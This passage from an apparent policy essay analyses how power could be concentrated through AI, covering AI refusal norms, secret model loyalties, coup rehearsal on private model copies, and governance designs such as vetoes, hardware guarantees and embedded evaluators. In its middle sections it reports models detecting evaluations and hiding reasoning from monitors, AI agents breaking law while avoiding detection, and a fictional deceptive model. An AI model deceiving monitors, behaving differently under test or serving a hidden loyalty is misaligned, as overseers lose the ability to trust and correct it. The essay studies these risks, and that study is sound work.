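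Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A company spokesperson told Mills the training delay was meant to allow for more security. Staff may have pressed for it, but Amodei had already argued in public for going slower, so we can't tell from the delay what would happen if he disagreed with them. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models altogether. Others told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

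In an earlier letter, employees did oppose a decision their companies were considering. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to refuse them too, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter did not stop OpenAI from supplying the department.

Competition weakens employees' case for a pause. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A decisive lead would remove this excuse, but employees might have little power left to insist on a pause if their company had gained that lead by automating its research.

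### Whether AI systems would refuse

AI systems could provide some of the resistance that human subordinates used to provide. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls Claude's constitution. The January 2026 version prohibits Claude from ever helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control. In less extreme cases, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, will remain accountable and are acting openly. Anthropic reasons that power grabs have traditionally needed "many hands", so Claude should think of itself as some of those hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

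OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which places OpenAI's fixed rules above instructions from businesses and users. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI wrote that humanity should control how AI is used. It ruled out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life. It addressed seizures of power less directly than Anthropic did.

Anthropic and OpenAI would both rather their models refuse than actively resist. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline a task openly, like a conscientious objector, but not to sabotage it or resist retraining. It also largely rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. OpenAI likewise doesn't want its models to enforce law or morality. This caution makes sense while nobody can be sure that a model's judgment is sound. But a company can retrain a model that refuses, which General Xu's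 superiors could not do to him.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes a simpler standard, which is that developers should build AI agents that refuse to break a core set of laws even when their users order them to. The law restrains human subordinates partly through fear of punishment, but an AI agent has no such fear. Without a built-in duty to obey the law, it could become what the paper calls an AI henchman, which breaks the law for its principal whenever it can avoid detection.

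The law is a more public standard than a company's view of legitimacy, and a chief executive can't change it alone. Forethought recommends law-following AI but notes that some dangerous acts, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law is. A leader can also gain power lawfully. For example, an AI system that obeyed every law could still help a president find and dismiss the officials who lost their protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

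These standards are useful only if training makes models follow them in situations their developers did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports some encouraging results. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a very different test, a set of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution also helped. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits. But these results concern a model's own misconduct, and a request from a chief executive with real authority may be harder to refuse.

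Other findings are less favourable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Tests are also becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that refuses when it suspects a test may not refuse when it believes the request is real. Mills' sources add that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead monitors about it. On this evidence, AI refusals may stop some abuses, but nobody can yet rely on them to stop a determined leader of the company that trains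 the model.

### Who can change the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI write, and can revise, the documents that are supposed to restrain them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when keeping it became a disadvantage, and its future leaders could do the same with its constitution. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models but not all of its specialised ones. According to Forethought, employees at AI companies in 2025 could use versions of models with few safety guardrails, so a leader who wanted a less restricted model might not have to retrain one.

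Governments can also apply pressure. After the Pentagon's win in the Washington appeals court, a company may lose the government as a customer for training its models to refuse improper orders.

A published rule that a model should refuse to help with a coup still has some value. If thousands of employees and customers know about the rule, a leader who wants to remove it has to explain why or do it in secret. Forethought argues that such rules become harder to remove once they are well established and barely reduce productivity. But the people most likely to notice a secret change are the researchers whom automation would replace.

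An AI workforce would also be less varied than the people it replaced. Suppose ten officials must approve an order, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. If ten copies of one model replaced them, and the model also had a 20% chance of refusing but every copy gave the same answer, the chance of a refusal would fall to 20%. Real officials influence one another and copies of a model don't always respond identically, so the true gap is smaller. Uniformity could help if the model had been successfully trained to refuse illegitimate orders, because every copy would refuse and a leader would have no waverers to bribe or frighten.

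A leader can practise a request on a private copy of an AI system before making it to the deployed one. Asking a general to join a coup is a serious risk, because the general may report it. With private access to a model, the leader can keep rewording the request, or call it a training exercise, until a version works. Nobody else will learn of the failed attempts unless the system records them and somebody outside the leader's control reads the record.

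## Proposals to build checks into a single AI project

Forethought recommends that AI companies guard their models against their own senior executives as well as against thieves, so that no leader can rehearse a coup on a private copy. It proposes this and several other measures against AI-enabled coups, especially for cases where one project is far ahead.

Auditors would search the models, the training data and the training code for secret loyalties. Several independent teams would try to make the models break their published rules. The company would also give several outside groups access to its strongest capabilities, so that its chief executive was never the only person with access to a superhuman strategist. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commanded enough of it to stage a coup.

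The chief executive still runs the company under this plan, but more people can notice a plot or match the plotters' resources. If auditors found a secret loyalty in a model and the company denied it, the government could refuse to buy that model. Using several suppliers helps only if their systems are separate. An army whose three suppliers all built on the same compromised model would have a single point of failure.

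Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. But it argues that no leader could remove certain protections alone, such as government oversight, and that many leaders would never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. It also thinks powerful people have good reason to agree to such limits early, before they know who will end up in control.

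### The committee in AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a leaked memo shows that the leading AI company's newest model may be working against its makers. The US government responds by putting an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders in charge of the project. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest, much as OpenAI's directors did.

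The committee has to decide whether to keep using the suspect model, which understands the evidence better than the members do. In one ending of the story, they vote six to four to continue, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, two members vote differently, so the committee decides six to four to slow down, and people keep control.

In the second ending, the government also gives the project most of the rival companies' computing power. Some of the people in charge realise that whoever controls the AI could control the world. The document that governs the AI's behaviour is vague about whose orders come first. A few executives and security staff could secretly add an instruction to obey only them, and then defeat the rest of the committee without a vote.

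The AI could be designed to obey only votes recorded in a log that every member can read. This would make a secret takeover harder but would not stop an open one. A coalition of ten equal members is not self-enforcing under majority rule, because seven could expel the other three and then be safe from one another.

### What a veto protects

Requiring everyone's consent would protect those three, but it can keep a project from acting in an emergency. Suppose five countries, A to E, run a project with one vote each. A, B, C and D support the following proposals, and E opposes them.

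| Proposal | Four votes are enough | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down the chips that E uses | E loses computing power | E keeps it |
| Start training a model that E considers unsafe | Training starts | Training does not start |
| Stop using a model that deceives its testers | Use stops | Use continues |

In the first case, E's veto protects E. In the second, it protects E and perhaps everyone else. In the third, it only blocks action, and all five countries stay exposed to the danger because one of them profits from the model. The veto's effect depends on what happens if the partners fail to agree.

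The partners could change that default by making permission to use a model expire every three months. If renewal needed all five votes, E could stop a dangerous model, but it could also demand concessions for renewing a safe one. If renewal needed only three votes, E could no longer demand concessions, and A to D could stop the deceptive model by declining to renew it. It would therefore be sensible to require unanimity for new actions and a majority for continuing old ones. This would still fail if three partners wanted to keep a dangerous model, and it wouldn't protect a sixth country whose messages all five wanted to read.

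### A project modelled on Intelsat

Countries of very different strength are unlikely to accept equal votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies handled this in Intelsat, which they founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States started with about 60% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American share, which required some European support. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

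Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), labelled a work in progress, adapts this to AI. The United States would get 52% of the shares, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would split 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies could not vote.

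The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Before the project sold any shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points already allotted, or 67.5%, enough to meet the voting requirement alone. It would still need the consent of five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' consent, so under its wording the United States could at first settle even major questions alone.

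Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy, partly because the median democratic leader is less likely to want a dictatorship than a leader picked at random. But the median leader has influence only over decisions that need several countries' votes. On questions that the United States could settle with its own 52% of the vote, the project would be no safer than if the American president at the time controlled it.

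The United States could also break the agreement by seizing the half of the data centres on its territory. The proposal therefore gives every founder access to kill switches for the data centres. It also splits the encrypted model among the founders, and two thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt it. These measures protect better than a vote. However, someone has to decrypt the model to run it, and any one founder could threaten to use a kill switch for its own ends.

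In 1973 the members of Intelsat capped the American share at 40%, in a renegotiation promised at the start. All sides had expected the American technological lead to shrink by then. An American lead in AI might grow instead, and Forethought notes that the United States may then be less willing to trade away its later influence.

### Rules built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips that would keep enforcing an agreement after one of the parties changed its mind. Each chip would have a second processor, in a tamper-resistant case, to check what the chip was doing. This processor could, for example, block the training of a very large model that had not passed safety tests.

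The processor would accept new rules only if every approving state had signed them with its cryptographic key. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without valid rules would lock. A majority could extend the existing rules, as in the five-country example, so that one state couldn't shut down everybody's chips.

A state could leave the agreement by going back to making ordinary chips, but this would take time and others would probably notice. It would be worse if a state secretly found a way around the restrictions and then vetoed any update, because only its rivals would still be bound. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement to be more stable if the chips only prove how they have been used and do not block any uses. A state could then break the agreement immediately, but the others could respond just as quickly.

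They test whether breaking it would pay with a simple model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race is worth $U$. The race has a probability $p$ of ending in catastrophe, and the state that defects first otherwise wins with probability $w$. Losing is worth nothing. A state keeps to the agreement if

$$U(1-p)w < 1.$$

If $U$ is 1.5 and $p$ is 10%, defecting is worthwhile only if the first mover has more than a 74% chance of winning. If $U$ is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, so even a small head start makes defecting tempting. The agreement is therefore weakest against leaders who care a great deal about winning or think the risk of catastrophe is small, and these are the leaders who most need to be restrained.

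The technology is also immature. A chip can measure a computation's size much more easily than it can identify its purpose, and may not be able to distinguish a drone dropping packages from one dropping bombs. Since the signatures belong to governments, the chips would protect states from one another but would not protect citizens from their own government. Aarne and Petrie suggest a partial safeguard, a baseline that would always permit small computations, much as a bill of rights guarantees basic freedoms.

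### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would leave AI development with several companies and place outsiders inside each. In his plan of 30 November 2026, he listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and limits on the pace of the whole industry.

The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. In September, Amodei had compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would report their findings, and the government would decide how to respond. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release. That power would cover internal models that Anthropic's trustees might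 not hear about in time.

A much more capable new model would also have to wait before helping to build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and started working with embedded evaluators. It can abandon both whenever it likes, whereas only Congress or a court could undo a law. But the law's effect would depend on whoever enforced it, and after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably press the agency that blocks models to spare a friendly company or punish a hostile one. Stanton quotes Amodei's call for a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

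David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. In October he had made a more specific complaint about a bill Anthropic had drafted, which covered any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. He said this threshold would eventually cover startups too (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first proposed slowing it down.

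The charge is somewhat convincing against rules with fixed costs. An audit that Anthropic can easily afford could be a serious expense for a company of 50 people, and a fixed threshold covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. The charge is less convincing against the waiting period, which would restrict the most advanced companies first. Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies at the true frontier, so a threshold that rose over time would address much of his objection.

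*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft asked for limits of their own. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that they would try to regulate AI but that the administration would veto whatever they passed.

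### How many people should share power

These designs divide power to prevent abuse. Dividing it among a larger and more varied group might also lead to better use of it. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the right values and would devote almost everything to them. Another one in 10,000 wants the same resources for something worthless. Everyone else is content with nearby resources and leaves the distant galaxies to these two types. The value of the future is then the first type's share of the two types combined, or zero if the first type is missing from the group that shares power.

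With 100 people in power, the expected value is about 1% of the maximum, because the group probably contains nobody of the first type. It rises to 9% with 1,000 people and 43% with 10,000, then levels off at 50%. If a few people would destroy everything given the chance, adding members eventually does more harm than good. Based on rough guesses about how common each type is, the best number is between 10,000 and a million. Even a much smaller group may do better than a lone ruler, who could end up surrounded by people who are afraid to argue.

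The model assumes that some values are correct and that the people in power differ as much as randomly chosen humans do. Members of a cabinet or a company's leadership are much more alike, so a real group would need to be larger to contain the same variety.

A bigger problem is that the model doesn't account for whether outsiders should have a say. Ten thousand people are about one in 800,000 of those alive. The model measures how well they use the universe's resources, and the other eight billion people benefit only if the powerful happen to care about them. It therefore can't show that even a million rulers would govern everyone else fairly.

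### One project or several

A more basic dispute is whether to have a single project at all. People who favour one usually begin by arguing that it would reduce racing, because competing companies have a reason to cut corners on safety and a merged project would have no domestic rival to beat. Combining everyone's computing power might also extend the lead over China, giving the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Security could improve, because spies would have fewer organisations to attack and the project could spend more on defence. Having fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for someone to build an AI that nobody can control.

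Opponents reply that a merger might alarm China into moving faster, and that a single project would be a more valuable target and attract more serious attacks. It could also fall behind if its managers were incompetent, since no competitor would show what they had missed. Companies also sometimes compete to be safer.

The most important objection is that a merger would remove the rivals that now restrain each company, even one that drops its own safeguards. A single project could have a divided board, auditors and market-like rules inside it, but its leaders could change these policies. If they dropped the internal checks, there might be nothing left to restrain the project.

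Forethought has published both views. Its report on coups advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. In a later note, Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, although it lists the concentration and abuse of power among the project's disadvantages compared with well-regulated private companies. Much of the disagreement depends on how well governments could regulate several companies at once. If a law like Amodei's could slow them all and protect their models from theft, it would provide the main benefits of a merger while keeping the companies as rivals. But if one company could ignore the law and pull far ahead, the world might end up with a single project anyway, without the checks that a planned one could have had.

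## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Internal checks worked unevenly in the four parties, the two companies and the US government. Some coalitions removed their leaders often but did little for outsiders. In Singapore, officials protected the public from corrupt ministers, but prime ministers stayed in office for decades. The table compares the conditions in each case with the results under each of the four meanings of a check.

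| | Japan (LDP) | Mexico (PRI) | Singapore (PAP) | China | OpenAI | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could remove the leader? | Rival factions | Nobody during a term | Senior ministers | Elders, until about 2012 | The board, if staff accepted it | The board | Voters and Congress |
| What did rivals control themselves? | Money and local votes | Little after the 1940s | Little | Personal networks | Labour and computing power | Votes for directors | Budgets, courts, suppliers' technology |
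| Was leaving worthwhile? | In 1993 | Rarely | Not after 1963 | No | Yes, for staff | Yes, for staff | Yes, but costly for suppliers |
| Did a fixed date force a change? | Occasionally | Every six years | No | Weakly, until 2018 | No | No | After two terms, since 1951 |
| Did an outside body enforce the rules? | Courts and voters, in part | Not until 1996 | Voters, weakly | No | State attorneys general, in part | Untested | Courts, in part |
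| **Leader removed** | Often | On schedule | No prime minister | 1987 and 1989 | For five days | No | By elections |
| **Decisions blocked** | Sometimes | Few | Few | Some, under Deng | First restructuring plan | None known | Some, often late |
| **Outsiders protected** | A little | Very little | From corruption | No | A little | Unclear | Partly |
| **Power given up after losing** | 1993 and 2009 | 2000 | Never tested | Never tested | Not by Altman | Never tested | Yes, as in 1953 and 2025 |

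Leaders were easiest to remove when their rivals had resources that did not come from the leader. The LDP's factions raised their own money and had loyal local supporters, and their hold over prime ministers weakened as those resources shrank. But people with independent resources can also use them to support a leader, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did when they brought the chief executive back.

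Mexico doesn't fit this pattern. By the 1950s a president's rivals controlled very little, yet every president left on time. A term limit seems able to make up for weak rivals as long as ambitious people are waiting for the job. China's presidency had a term limit too, but Xi had sidelined his most likely successors by the time he repealed it.

Coalitions that easily removed their leaders did not treat outsiders better than other coalitions did. Outsiders gained more from officials with a duty to the public, such as Singapore's corruption investigators and the attorneys general who examined OpenAI's restructuring. They also gained more from the Japanese rebels of 1993, who needed voters for a new party. Japan, Mexico and the United States were the only cases in which rulers gave up power after losing, and in all three an opposition could win elections.

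Seven cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in $2^5 = 32$ ways, so seven cases cover less than a quarter of the possibilities. China lacked rival parties, independent courts and competitive elections all at once, so nobody can tell from its history which of them would have stopped Xi.

### How dictators lose power

Larger samples confirm that insiders are a dictator's main danger. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In the 303 cases with a clear cause, insiders removed 205 leaders, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik calls the 205 removals coups, but many of the insiders were not soldiers, including the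 colleagues who removed Khrushchev.

*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) reports figures from the same research for all changes of leader, including lawful ones. About two-thirds broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. If this count and the earlier one define rule-breaking in roughly the same way, insiders forced out the leader in about 45% of all changes (two-thirds of 68%).

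These numbers overstate insiders' power because they cover only leaders who left office. A dictator whom nobody dares to challenge for thirty years counts as one departure at most, and if he dies naturally, he is not among the 303 at all. Svolik points out that dictators who have escaped their allies' control usually lose power in some other way. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule. Insiders who remove a leader also seldom free anyone else. Fewer than a quarter of the changes of leader in autocracies since the Second World War led to democracy.

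### Which rules restrain a ruler

Boix and Svolik found that dictators who govern with a legislature tend to stay in office longer, as their model predicts. But a legislature alone can't explain much, because most dictatorships have one. Meng (2020) found in *Constraining Dictatorship* that between 1946 and 2008 autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time. Yet 44% of autocratic leadership changes were not peaceful.

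Parties and legislatures also seem to help only with quarrels inside the ruling group. Sudduth's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* separates coups that replace the leader from coups that replace the whole regime. In research with Nam Kyu Kim, Sudduth found that these institutions make leader-replacing coups less likely but have no detectable effect on regime-replacing coups, which made up more than 62% of coups between 1946 and 2010. Insiders with a seat in the legislature can press their complaints there, but people without a seat gain nothing from the legislature and may resent it. An AI company's board could similarly settle disputes among executives without giving anyone else a reason to trust the company.

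Meng argues that a rule restrains a ruler only if it moves real power to particular people who could take over. Tanzania and Guinea both had a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections after independence. Tanzania also adopted term limits, named the vice president as successor and rarely changed who held that job. In Guinea, President Sékou Touré left the post of defence minister empty more than half the time and replaced its holders after less than three years on average. Tanzania has had four peaceful handovers of power. When Touré died in 1984, the army seized power before anyone could settle the succession and abolished the party, the legislature and the constitution.

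The book's main dataset covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. Succession rules and real sharing of cabinet posts were associated with longer rule and fewer coup attempts, while term limits mattered much less, as Wescott (2021) notes in a review. Meng (2021) adds in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that African autocracies were more likely to hand over power peacefully if their constitution named the vice president as successor. Naming someone without a power base did not work, because other factions had little reason to respect the choice.

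This suggests that Mexico's bargain over the succession may have mattered as much as the ban on re-election that got presidents out of office, because the bargain gave the new president complete control of the party and its jobs. A term limit without a strong successor would be more like China's presidential term limit, which was abolished in 2018.

Succession rules may also make a leader safer. *Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein, 2017) found that dictators with such rules faced fewer coup attempts, since people who expect to inherit power have more to gain by waiting. Safer dictators might be more willing to adopt the rules, so the paper also used instrumental variables, a method that looks for differences in the rules that arise for reasons unrelated to the risk of a coup. The result held, but the method works only if those reasons really are unrelated, and some researchers still think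 that dictators name heirs mainly when they already feel secure. If Frantz and Stein are right, a succession rule makes allies less likely to remove the leader early but improves the chance of an orderly departure later.

Departing leaders can also restrain their successors, at least for a while. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, measures the power of autocrats around the world using Google Ngram, a record of how often words appear in books. It argues that ageing leaders' efforts to manage the succession create an important but temporary check on whoever comes next. Lee Kuan Yew's years in his successors' cabinets and the fading influence of China's elders both fit this account.

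### When factions help the leader

Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue in *How Dictatorships Work* that divisions among the people who seize power often make personal rule more likely, so factions do not always restrain leaders. Their data cover dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 and track signs of personal rule, such as whether the leader personally controls the security services and appointments to the party's leadership. A leader facing several small factions can reward one for its support and exclude the others, whereas a united party can bargain as a group and threaten to replace him.

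Suppose a leader needs the support of three out of five factions. If the factions negotiate separately, he can offer a little to whichever three will accept the least, and each accepts for fear of being left out. If all five have agreed on a minimum set of concessions, he has to grant it. These two situations resemble Myerson's absolute leader, who deals with each captain alone, and his leader with a court. Japan's factions could restrain prime ministers partly because they had their own resources and often combined against a common rival.

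Attempts to remove a leader can also backfire. In data on 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, dictators' personal power often rose sharply after a failed coup, because they then knew who their enemies were and had a reason to act. In the much milder case of OpenAI, three of the four directors who voted to remove Altman left the board.

Economic growth offers some evidence of how personal rule affects outsiders. Between 1961 and 2010, economies grew by an average of 1.37% a year in autocracies where one person held most of the power and 2.31% in other autocracies. At those rates, an economy would roughly double in fifty years under personal rule and triple under other autocracies. Poor or violent countries may be more likely to get personal rulers, so the gap does not prove that sharing power among insiders makes everyone richer. But it does suggest that outsiders do better, on average, when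 insiders can restrain the leader, even if nobody intends to help outsiders.

### Why the comparison could mislead

Political scientists study the ruling parties of Japan, Mexico, Singapore and China because those parties lasted. But Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied dictatorships worldwide from 1946 to 2008 and found that most ruling parties could not survive the death or departure of their founding leader. These included many that researchers had classed as leading examples of single-party rule.

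Looking only at survivors can make a dangerous arrangement seem safe. If 100 parties began with strong factions and 80 of them broke up within ten years, someone who studied only the other 20 could conclude that factions can restrain leaders without destroying the party. An AI company that copied the LDP's factions might split instead, as OpenAI did when Anthropic's founders left.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a rule from the balance of power that produced it. Meng argues that leaders who take office in a weak position are more likely to accept limits. Their rivals could have restrained them anyway, so we may attribute to the written limits what the rivals did. Cases where the balance later shifted are more informative. China's term limit disappeared within six years of Xi's rise, while Mexico's survived presidents who dominated almost everything else, though none of them had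 more than six years in power. The rule therefore helped to preserve the conditions for its own survival, which makes Mexico the best evidence here that a rule can have some effect of its own.

For now, a company's leaders are easier to restrain than a state's. People who plot against a dictator risk prison or death, whereas OpenAI's directors lost their seats. A chief executive also has to obey courts he does not appoint. Evidence from dictatorships may therefore understate how well insiders can restrain an AI company today. If an AI company gained a decisive lead, its employees would have fewer other places to work and its leaders would have less to fear from courts, so the comparison with dictatorships would fit better.

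The party cases look more encouraging than they should because some of the restraint that looks internal came from voters. For example, LDP politicians turned against Ishiba after two election defeats. Japan, Mexico and Singapore all held elections, although Mexico's were often fraudulent and Singapore's opposition had little chance of winning. China's leaders did not have to worry about losing elections, and their collective leadership ended in personal rule. One country is weak evidence, but an AI coalition that faced no elections would resemble China more than Japan in this respect.

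### Which conditions an AI coalition could meet

OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on outside suppliers for computing power, so people whom the chief executive did not appoint could shut down much of their work. Each supplier has less leverage when there are more of them. Suppose a company needs at least 70 of its 100 data centres to keep running. If one supplier owns 60 of them, it can stop the company alone. If three suppliers own 20 each, two would have to act together to stop it, and both would risk losing its business to the third. OpenAI's freedom to use suppliers other than Microsoft has therefore weakened Microsoft as a check on the company. Suppliers that own shares, as Google does in Anthropic, have a further reason not to interfere. In a state project, the government could own or commandeer all the data centres unless the founders had deliberately divided control.

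Researchers at these companies can still find other jobs easily. A government could take away that option by merging the companies, long before a decisive lead or automation would. Secrecy rules might then stop people from using what they knew in another job, and officials could revoke a critic's clearance, as they did with Oppenheimer.

Courts are more likely to restrain a company than a state project. Judges can order a company to hand over records or stop selling a product, and the government can enforce the order. In a state project, the government would be the defendant, and the judges who let the Pentagon keep its ban on Anthropic showed that courts may give the government wide latitude in military matters. Courts may also act too late in either setting. Both courts in the Anthropic dispute decided within about a month whether to suspend the measures against the company, but did not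 rule on whether the measures were lawful until August and September. Even a month could be too long if a leader needed only a few weeks to take control of a model.

A fixed term for the head would be the easiest condition to write into a company's charter, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have one. Six years would be very long given how fast AI changes, but even a two-year term would mean little if the head could renew it or dismiss every plausible successor. The African evidence favours naming a successor in advance and giving that person some real power, perhaps over security or the computing budget. The departing head would also have to hand over access to the models and leave. Otherwise the head could keep control without the office, as Calles did for years in Mexico. In an American state project, the president's term limit would provide one fixed date, but it would not apply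 to the project's managers, who could outlast several presidents, as Hoover did at the FBI.
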